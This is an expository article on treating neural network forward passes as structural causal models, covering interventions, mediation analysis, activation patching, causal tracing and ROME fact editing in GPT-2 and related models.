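# Whether neural networks are causal models: reading a forward pass as structural equations

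## What it means to read a forward pass as structural equations

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through many small arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps, called weights, until the outputs suit the task. The weights then stay fixed, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight and step, but nobody can tell from a list of weights why a large network gets one question right and another wrong, which is what the field of interpretability tries to find out.

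Epidemiologists and economists mostly have to work out what causes what from data, without access to the machinery that produced it. Causal inference developed around this problem, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the field much of its present formal language. Its central concept is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. A forward pass looks much like an SCM, since every number inside the network is computed from earlier numbers by a known formula. Researchers have accepted so readily that a neural network *is* a causal model that papers now mention it as background. The implications are much less settled. Treating the network as a causal model justifies experiments in which someone changes a value inside it and observes the output, but leaves open which internal values are worth changing and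 whether such experiments lead to one explanation of the network or to several that fit equally well.

### Structural causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of an SCM, which has four parts. The first is a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The second is a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. The third is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. The function f_i computes V_i from its parents, meaning its direct causes inside the model, and possibly from some exogenous variables as well: v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i). The fourth is a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

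The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. If the graph has no cycles, the model is easy to solve by fixing the values of the exogenous variables U, then repeatedly computing the variables whose parents all have values until none are left. Each setting of U therefore determines every value in the model.

A system of structural equations is causal because it has a rule for interventions. The intervention do(Z = z) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z, and the system is solved again with every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example in which atmospheric pressure determines both a barometer's reading and whether a storm arrives. Seeing a low reading makes a storm more likely, but forcing the needle down doesn't affect the weather, because this only removes the needle's dependence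 on pressure, and the storm never depended on the needle.

A counterfactual asks what one particular case would have looked like under an intervention. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Thomas Icard summarises Pearl's three-step procedure for answering it. Abduction uses observations of the case to narrow down the outside values, action makes the intervention, and prediction solves the altered model with the remaining outside values.

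Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. From bottom to top, association concerns what seeing one variable reveals about another, intervention concerns what happens when a variable is set, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Scientists who study the outside world usually have data from the bottom rung but want answers from the higher ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that all three rungs are accessible in a trained network. Drawing inputs, running forward passes and recording activations gives the observational distribution, and modifying the computation from outside gives the interventional and counterfactual distributions.

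### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s), which returns s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that forward pass. A layer is a row of neurons that all take their inputs from the row before.

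Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, that is, a list of numbers, at each token position. Interpretability researchers call these running vectors the residual stream, because every layer adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, layer l at position t computes

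z_t^l = z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l + m_t^l

where a is the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and m is the output of a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Attention draws on no later position, so an activation further along in the text is never a cause of one further back, and the graph has no loops.

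### A network small enough to solve by hand

XOR, or exclusive or, is the function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is a stock example in textbooks because, as Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, explains, the two inputs with answer 1 sit at opposite corners of a square. No single straight line separates them from the other two corners, so no linear model can compute the function. Two hidden neurons are enough:

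h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2h2

Read as an SCM, the network has x1 and x2 as exogenous variables and h1, h2 and y as endogenous ones. Arrows run from both inputs to both hidden neurons and from both hidden neurons to y, with no arrow between h1 and h2. Solving the equations in causal order gives the first five columns below, and the last column shows the output under the intervention do(h2 = 0).

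| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y under do(h2 = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron h1 counts the ones in the input. The neuron h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. At input (1,1), the intervention replaces h2's equation with the constant 0. The value of h1 stays at 2 because h2 is not one of its causes, and y becomes 2 − 2·0 = 2.

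No input produces that output, even if the inputs can be any real numbers. If s = x1 + x2, then y is 0 when s is at or below 0, rises to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and equals 2 − s after that, so it never exceeds 1. The intervention sets h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, a state no input can produce, because h1 = 2 requires s = 2, which makes h2 equal to 1. Interventions on large networks can also create unreachable states, and it is unclear how much these interventions reveal about how the network ordinarily works.

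The same table shows how the three rungs differ. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. Of the three inputs on which h2 is 0, two give y = 1, so the probability of y = 1 after observing h2 = 0 is 2/3. Forcing h2 to 0 on all four inputs gives outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the probability of y = 1 drops to 1/2. The probabilities differ because only observing h2 = 0 rules out the input (1,1). For a counterfactual, suppose a run ended in y = 0 and we ask what y would have been with h2 set to 0. Abduction leaves two candidate inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), which give 0 and 2 under the intervention, so each answer has probability 1/2. If the input is also known, there is only one answer. In experiments on networks the input is nearly always recorded, and a counterfactual then amounts to a second forward pass on the same input with one equation changed.

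Setting a variable to a constant is only the simplest way to intervene on a network. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small feedforward network as an SCM and classifies the usual interpretability experiments by how they change its equations. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, while giving a group of neurons a different formula that still depends on their inputs is a soft one. Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run. In the XOR network, h2 is 0 on (0,1), so copying it into a run on (1,1) has the same effect as do(h2 = 0), and y is again 2.

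### The general result

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state in Proposition 1 of *Neural Network Attributions* that every feedforward network with layers l_1 to l_n has a corresponding SCM. In this SCM, the endogenous variables are the neurons, the functions are the ones the layers compute, and the exogenous variables act as causes of the input neurons.

Each neuron beyond the input layer is by construction a function of the neurons in the layer before it, so neuron j of layer i equals f_ij(l_(i−1)). We can treat each input neuron as a function of some outside variable, l_1i = f_1i(u_i), and put a probability distribution on the outside variables. Every neuron then has an equation that uses only variables that come earlier, so the graph has no loops and the network meets all the requirements of an SCM.

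In this version the input neurons are endogenous and depend on variables outside the network. McGrath and colleagues treat the input itself as exogenous, as the XOR example did. The choice makes no difference to experiments inside the network. But if the inputs depend on outside variables, they can share common causes. This is convenient for photographs, where whatever affects one pixel tends to affect its neighbours without any pixel causing another.

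Corollary 1.1 shrinks the model. Any such SCM reduces to one with only the input and output layers in it. To prove this, take the function for an output neuron, whose arguments are neurons in layer n − 1, and substitute for each argument its own function of layer n − 2. The output is now a function of layer n − 2. Repeat, layer by layer, until only input neurons remain. For XOR the result is one equation,

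y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted the reduced model because they were studying attribution, or how much each input contributes to an output. They measure this by an average causal effect, which for a binary input is the expected output under do(x1 = 1) minus the expected output under do(x1 = 0). For XOR with x2 evenly split between 0 and 1, both expectations are 1/2, so the average causal effect of x1 is zero, even though flipping x1 changes the output by one at every input. They call the difference for one fixed input the individual causal effect, and point out that the gradients commonly used for attribution are a limiting case of it, as the change to the input approaches zero.

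The reduced model gives the same answers as the full one for every intervention on inputs, but it can't answer do(h2 = 0) because it has no equation for h2. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which any black box is a causal model with one hidden variable, the box's output as a function of its input. Being an SCM is therefore a weak condition. The choice of variables determines how much the model contains, and one network supports many choices (the XOR network has others besides h1 and h2).

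A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden state back into itself, so a graph with a single node for the hidden state has an arrow from that node to itself. Models with loops may fail to determine a unique distribution over their variables. Unrolling the network in time removes the loop by giving the hidden state a separate variable at each step, h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t). All arrows then run forward, and Proposition 1 applies as before. Eliminating the hidden states by substitution leaves arrows from each input to the outputs at its own step and at later steps. When the network's output at one step is its input at the next, as in sequence prediction, earlier inputs cause later ones, which violates an assumption the attribution method makes for feedforward networks.

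Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that networks "can be trivially interpreted as SCMs". McGrath and colleagues title a section "the compute graph is the causal graph", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the framing standard. One may wonder what such a trivial interpretation adds. In most sciences, finding the causal graph is the hard part, but here the source code specifies it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) concludes from this that intervening on individual neurons merely reproduces the architecture, because it reveals a causal link from each neuron to everything downstream. Its own experiments instead change the input and let the effects propagate through the unchanged network.

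A network's wiring seems to settle whether an arrow exists, but not the other things one might want to learn from an intervention. In the XOR network, the arrow from h2 to y is present for all four inputs, but do(h2 = 0) changes the output for only one of them, by 2. In a network with billions of weights, nobody knows beforehand how large such effects are or how they divide between direct and indirect routes. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete description of a language model as one giant composite function would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of its behaviour. An SCM that includes every neuron is such a description. The causal reading adds precise questions about the function, most of which can be answered with one or two forward passes.

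### A model of the network and a model of the world

When McGrath and colleagues call a neural network a causal model, they are describing its computation. They explicitly deny claiming that the network has learned what causes what in the world, though readers may well take the phrase that way. A network that predicts storms from barometer readings has an SCM with an arrow from the reading to the prediction. The arrow correctly describes the program, but it is no evidence that barometers cause storms.

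Xia and colleagues study whether a network could come to match the world's causal structure given enough data. They use what they call neural causal models, which are SCMs whose variables stand for things in the world and whose functions are feedforward networks. They prove that networks are expressive enough, since for any SCM with no loops and with variables that take finitely many values, there is a neural causal model that agrees with it on all three rungs. But they also prove that for almost every such SCM (all except a set of measure zero), agreement on passively collected data does not guarantee agreement about interventions.

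Two systems of equations can fit the same observations but disagree about interventions, as a pair in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows (the numbers here are chosen for convenience). Let Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 7X + W, where W is 3U + V. Combining the equation for Y with either equation for Z gives two systems with exactly the same solutions, so passively observing X, Y and Z cannot distinguish them. But if Y is forced to 0 when X is 1 and U and V are 0, the original system gives Z = 1, while the rewritten one still gives Z = 7. A network trained only on observations can learn either system, or another that fits equally well. Adding layers does not solve this problem, but Xia and colleagues solve it in some cases by supplying assumptions about the causal graph from outside.

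Their theorem is irrelevant to experiments inside a trained network, because the researcher already knows the equations and doesn't need to infer them from the activations.

Changing a model's input is easily confused with changing the feature of the world that the input records. Typing a higher figure into the income field of a loan-scoring program changes only that field, whereas paying the applicant a higher wage might also change the savings and debts recorded in other fields. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate variables for the true features of the object and the inputs to the algorithm. Each input ordinarily equals its feature, but an intervention on the input changes it without changing the feature or anything the feature causes in the world. To predict the result, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the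 output, not how income, savings and debts affect one another or whether what the program predicts is itself a cause of the features.

SHAP, a widely used software package for attribution, divides credit among inputs by comparing outputs when some inputs are kept and others are dropped. The dropped inputs still need values. One option is to average the output over the values they tend to take given the kept inputs. The other is to average over their ordinary distribution, which is what an intervention on the kept inputs would call for. Janzing and colleagues compare the options on the program f(x1, x2) = x1, with two binary inputs that are always equal. At input (1,1), the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Averaging over values given the kept inputs credits half of that excess, 1/4, to x2, even though x2 plays no part in the computation. Interventional averaging gives x2 no credit.

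They conclude that the interventional version is the right one, which seems clearly right for a question about the program. Its drawback, as with the XOR network, is that it involves running the program on combinations that never occur in the data, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0.

### Definitions or causes

A remaining objection to reading a forward pass as structural equations is that a trained network is a mathematical function, and functions do not contain causes. For example, 3 and 4 do not cause their sum to be 7. The equation y = h1 − 2h2 tells us what y is, much as a definition would. If that is all it does, then changing h2 and seeing y change only shows us what the definition already implied. *A Theory of Structural Determination*, a paper on what structural equations represent, cites a minimum requirement from philosophers that strengthens the objection. They require causal counterfactuals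 to relate distinct events, which rules out relating one fact to itself under another description.

The objection is correct about functions. The XOR function is just four pairs of inputs and outputs, and the formula 1 − |1 − x1 − x2| gives the same four pairs without h2. There is therefore no fact about what *the function* would have returned had h2 been 0. A related point applies to an axiom from the attribution literature, which requires equal attributions for any two implementations that agree on all inputs. Two such implementations are the same function, and Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is pointless if it concerns functions rather than algorithms.

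But a forward pass is also a process that a machine carries out. The machine computes h1, computes h2, and combines them, and someone can intervene between these steps. Icard works out what this means for programs in general. He defines an intervention as an operation that takes a program and returns a modified one. The modified program sets the chosen variables at the start. Before each instruction, it checks whether the instruction would write to one of those variables and, if so, keeps the value unchanged. One variable is a direct cause of another if some change to the first alters the second while everything else is held fixed in this way. The causal facts are about what the modified programs do when they run, so they don't depend on reading equations as definitions.

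Icard distinguishes this from SCMs, whose equations, he writes, "do not simulate; they describe". The two can imply different counterfactuals. In his example, Bea and Cam would each like to help Alf if he is in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already on the way. Both check once, see nobody, and set off, so if Alf were in trouble, both would go. Yet if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. No SCM can make both counterfactuals true, because if setting A makes both B and C true, then setting A and B together must leave C true as well. The program can make both true because it reads the variables for Bea and Cam going before it writes to them.

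A forward pass writes each activation once, before any later step reads it, so holding h2 at 0 throughout the run has the same effect as replacing h2's equation with h2 = 0. Icard's programs and Pearl's equations therefore agree, at least for feedforward networks.

The reply requires the machine's steps to be modular, which in causal modelling means that one mechanism can be disrupted without disrupting the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, from the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for a proper intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must take over X completely, must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X, must not itself stem from something that affects Y by another route, and must leave Y's other causes as they were. Overwriting h2 with 0 meets all four, since the old formula for h2 no longer operates, h1 keeps its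 value, and the formula for y stays the same. Few systems outside a computer allow such clean interventions. Nobody knows how to alter the moon's pull on the tides, for example, without moving some other mass that would also pull on them.

The requirement of distinct events still rules out some variables. If T is defined as h1 + h2, nobody can set T to 5 while h1 stays at 2 and h2 at 1, so T is a redescription of the two neurons and not a further effect of them. But if the program computed the sum, wrote it to a separate memory cell, and had later steps read that cell, one could overwrite the cell without changing h1 or h2. That difference in implementation alone would make T as good a variable as any.

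That is uncomfortable, because programs that run networks fast often avoid storing intermediate values. They merge several steps into a single operation, so an intermediate value may sit in a register for an instant or never exist at all. If h2 exists for an instant, the reply still holds, since a step took place and a programmer could have changed it by rewriting the merged operation. The case is worse if a compiler has replaced the three XOR equations with 1 − |1 − x1 − x2| or a four-row table. The outputs on the four inputs stay the same, but nothing on the chip corresponds to h2, and do(h2 = 0) describes no change that anyone could make to that process. As with Z in the rewritten equations, substitution preserved every solution but removed a variable that could be intervened on.

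One reply is that do(h2 = 0) is only an operation on the equations, so it need not be possible to carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a setting intervention and contrasts it with accounts on which an intervention must be possible in some further sense. Pearl's operator requires only setting. But then the statement is about the network as written down, which partly restores the objection that its equations are mere definitions.

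To overwrite an activation, an experimenter has to run code that computes the activation and makes it accessible. Her findings are causal facts about that code. Whether they also apply to a merged and compiled version deployed to the public depends on whether that version still goes through the same steps, and identical outputs on every input do not establish that it does.

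## Gender bias and factual recall in GPT-2: effects carried by neurons and by hidden states

A network's causal graph doesn't show how large the effects along its arrows are or how much of an effect passes through each path. The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. Comparing treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including the effect of the extra aspirin. But a manufacturer that wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without it.

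Causal mediation analysis is the part of causal inference that splits effects in this way. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable on a path from the cause to the outcome. Around 2020, interpretability researchers began to treat parts of language models as mediators. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. Let x* be the reference value of the cause (no drug) and x the new value (drug). Write Z(x) for the value the mediator takes under x, and Y(x, z) for the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is z. Then

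total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, she doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as she would have taken with it. These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from a controlled direct effect, which holds the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because his aspirin intake stays at zero, but it has a controlled direct effect if everyone must take aspirin.

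In the XOR network, where y = h1 − 2h2, changing the input from (1,0) to (1,1) raises h1 from 1 to 2, raises h2 from 0 to 1 and lowers y from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1. Raising h1 alone gives y = 2, an indirect effect of +1. Raising h2 alone gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, an indirect effect of −2. These two effects partly cancel to give the total. If h2 is the chosen mediator, the +1 through h1 counts as the direct effect, since "direct" only means "not through the chosen mediator".

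The parts add up here because y is a weighted sum of the two neurons. Pearl shows that in general the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*, and that this becomes a simple sum in linear models. Adding a ReLU to the output neuron, so that y = ReLU(h1 − 2h2), breaks the simple sum. The network still gives the right answer on all four inputs, but raising h2 alone now gives ReLU(−1) = 0, an effect of −1 instead of −2. The two indirect effects then sum to 0, while the total effect is still −1. The missing −1 comes from an interaction between the neurons, because raising h2 lowers the output by 1 when h1 is 1 and by 2 when h1 is 2.

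### Gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to GPT-2's choice of pronouns. They filled 17 templates with 169 professions to make prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their bias measure y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, so a model with no preference scores 1. For the nurse prompt, GPT-2 assigns 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Their set-gender intervention replaces the profession with a word of the gender opposite to the stereotype. This changes the nurse prompt to "The man said that", for which GPT-2 assigns 31.5% to "he" and 2.4% to "she", a ratio of 13.1.

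They express every effect as a proportional change from the unaltered prompt (labelled "null"), and average over prompts:

total effect = y(set-gender) / y(null) − 1
natural direct effect = y(set-gender, mediator as in null) / y(null) − 1
natural indirect effect = y(null, mediator as in set-gender) / y(null) − 1

For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they recorded its activation at the word "man" in the "man" prompt, then ran the "nurse" prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. This method is activation patching, which became a routine tool years later.

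They studied attention separately. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights that set how much a token position draws from each earlier one. The prompts came mainly from Winobias, a dataset of ambiguous sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the stereotyped continuation is "was caring" and the other is "was screaming". The intervention replaces "she" with "he", and the mediators are the heads' attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

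| Model | Parameters | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron indirect effects, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82M | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights scored only 0.12 on professions and 0.07 on Winobias, so training produces nearly all of the effect. The professions measure mixes bias with ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses, with a ratio of exactly 1, would still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man", and if its ratio after "man" stayed at 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. The Winobias measure doesn't have this problem, since a model that treats "she" and "he" alike scores 0. On Winobias,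 the effect mostly grows with model size.

Patching all the neurons at the profession word at once is equivalent to changing the word, so their joint indirect effect equals the total effect by definition. The effects of patching the neurons one at a time sum to a small fraction of the total effect. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.5 independently of one another, their separate effects would sum to 5, but their joint effect would be 1.5^10 − 1, or about 57. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other metrics, so the use of ratios is probably not the whole explanation.

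They also found that the effect was sparse. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Of these neurons, 57% were in the word embedding (the vector that represents a token before the first layer) or in the first layer. The sparsity is less striking given that copying the whole embedding is the same as changing the word. The embedding has twelve layers above it and so contains about one in thirteen of the neurons, which means it was clear before the experiment that 8% of the neurons could produce the whole effect.

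Intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads that a greedy search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The effects of single heads did nearly add up to their joint effect, with the sum differing from it by 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which Vig and colleagues called surprising for such a nonlinear model.

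Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the interaction between a mediator and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of how far the mediator moves, how far the bypass moves, and how sharply the rest of the network curves in between. Swapping a single pronoun moves the mediator and the bypass only a little, which may be why the interaction is small. If so, the tidy decomposition depends as much on the choice of prompts as on how GPT-2 works.

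### What medicine has to assume and a network does not

Nobody can measure a natural indirect effect on a person. It requires the outcome for a patient who goes untreated but takes as much aspirin as she would have taken if treated, and the only way to find out that amount is to treat her. Researchers therefore infer average effects from groups, which requires assumptions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state a standard one, sequential ignorability. With T the treatment, M the mediator and X the characteristics measured beforehand, it has two parts:

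{Y(t′, m), M(t)} is independent of T, given X
Y(t′, m) is independent of M(t), given T = t and X

In words, the treatment is as good as random among people with the same characteristics, and the value of the mediator is as good as random among those who also received the same treatment. Randomising the treatment guarantees the first part but not the second. Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The question was whether the report changed their tolerance of the Klan by changing their concern for public order. The experimenters randomised the reports but could not randomise the concern. A student's political ideology might well affect both concern and tolerance, and no data from such an experiment can rule that out.

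A network has no hidden common cause of the mediator and the output, because both depend only on the input and the weights, which the experimenter has. She can also run the same prompt repeatedly with a different change each time, so the combination that is impossible in a patient takes only a forward pass with one recorded number copied in. Imai and colleagues also have to assume that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how it came about. People might respond differently to aspirin they chose and aspirin they were told to take, but the later equations in a network use only the mediator's value.

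Effects along a particular path are harder still to estimate in people. Suppose the treatment affects a variable W, which affects the outcome both along the path under study and along another path that the analysis excludes. W would then have to take its treated value for one path and its untreated value for the other. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference (2014)* cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, it makes natural direct and indirect effects impossible to identify. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this situation for every mediator in a transformer, because whatever an earlier layer wrote also reaches later layers without passing through the mediator.

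Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect can nevertheless be used to compute the effect when the equations are available. In each equation, arguments on the chosen paths take their new values, and all other arguments keep their old ones. For the path from x2 through h2 to y in the XOR network, the equation for h2 receives x2 = 1 while the equation for h1 still receives x2 = 0. That gives h2 = 1, h1 = 1 and y = −1, which is the same change of −2 found before. A program can give the two equations different values of x2 by storing both.

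In transformers this is called path patching. *Interpretability in the Wild (2022)* used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. To measure how one attention head affects a later one directly, the method

1. records activations on the original prompt and on a changed one;
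2. runs the original prompt with the first head at its changed value and every other head frozen at its original value, and saves what the later head would have computed;
3. runs the original prompt again with only the later head set to that saved value.

This removes every route through a third head. Feedforward layers are recomputed, so a route through one still counts as direct. Which routes count as direct again depends on the variables the experimenter holds fixed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching (2023)* turned the procedure into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

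### Tracing a fact through hidden states

Vig and colleagues patched neurons and attention weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) patched hidden states to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. A hidden state is the whole residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the clean run, they give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one hidden state to its clean value and let everything downstream recompute.

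The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is how much the probability rises in the corrupted run when that state is restored to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Indirect effects were large in two places in the grid of tokens and layers. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, where large effects were inevitable because the model computes its answer from the final hidden state at the last token. The other, a new finding, was the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Restoring the contributions of feedforward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

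Meng and colleagues then ran a path-specific version, in which they restored a hidden state as before but froze that token's feedforward layers at their corrupted values, so the restored state could act only through other routes. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. These results suggest that early states matter because the middle feedforward layers take them as input. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers look up stored facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

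To test this, they changed the weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of a feedforward layer as a store of paired vectors, with a key for each subject and a value for information about that subject. It finds the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and makes the smallest suitable change to the matrix so that the key maps to that value. On a standard test of edited facts, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Successfully editing a fact at the identified location looks like strong evidence that the fact is stored there.

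### Carrying a fact and storing it

The indirect effects of successive hidden states can add up to more than the total effect, so one cannot read them as shares of it. Suppose a = x, b = a and y = b, so that each variable copies the one before it. Restoring a brings back the whole effect of x on y, and so does restoring b, so the two indirect effects sum to twice the total. The effect of b is large even though b only copies a. Similarly, a high tracing effect at layer 15 shows that information about the Space Needle passes through that state in a form later layers can use, but it doesn't show whether layer 15 retrieved the information or received it from earlier layers.

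Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and the success of a ROME edit at the same layer, defined as the rise in the probability of the new, false answer as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If facts are best edited where tracing locates them, the two measures should be positively correlated. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

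These figures call for caution, partly because there was little variance left for tracing to explain. ROME averaged 99% success at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so almost any layer worked well. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relation came from an artificial task that closely matched tracing, which used fine-tuning to make the model answer a noised prompt correctly.

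Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has accumulated at others. This is not very surprising in terms of structural equations. Tracing sets one variable to a value the network produced on another run, while editing replaces one of the *functions*, for all inputs, with a new one that an optimiser has chosen because it yields the desired answer. Similarly, the XOR network can be made to output 1 on (1,1) by changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1, or the weight on h1 from 1 to 3/2. The first change leaves the other three answers intact and the second spoils two of them, but both get a perfect score if success is measured only at (1,1).

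ROME's success is weaker evidence for the storage hypothesis than it first appears, because similar edits also succeed in places where tracing finds little effect. The tracing result still shows how much restoring a given hidden state raises the probability of a given answer after a specific kind of noise is added to the subject. Claims about where the model stores the fact, or where an engineer should intervene to change it, need separate evidence.

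### Choosing the inputs, the replacement value and the metric

Even a claim about one contrast depends on choices that the network's equations don't settle, such as how to corrupt the input. Meng and colleagues had added noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of real prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The clear peak for feedforward layers around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper picture. But a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any text, and it can disrupt the mechanism under study. In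 the IOI task, noise made a head that normally helps the model notice a repeated name look harmful.

The two corruptions also test different things, because noise removes most information about the subject, including the fact that it is a building, whereas swapping one landmark for another removes only what distinguishes the two. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the changed input largely defines the task. If an IOI prompt is changed by inserting a random name, the experiment measures how the model scores the right name above a random one, which is only part of completing the sentence.

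A similar choice arises when researchers test a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. They ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with something uninformative, and check whether the behaviour survives. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, the value from another input, or a constant learned to do as little damage as possible. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in this procedure. More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) made the choice part of the definition, evaluating a circuit only together with a stated patching setting.

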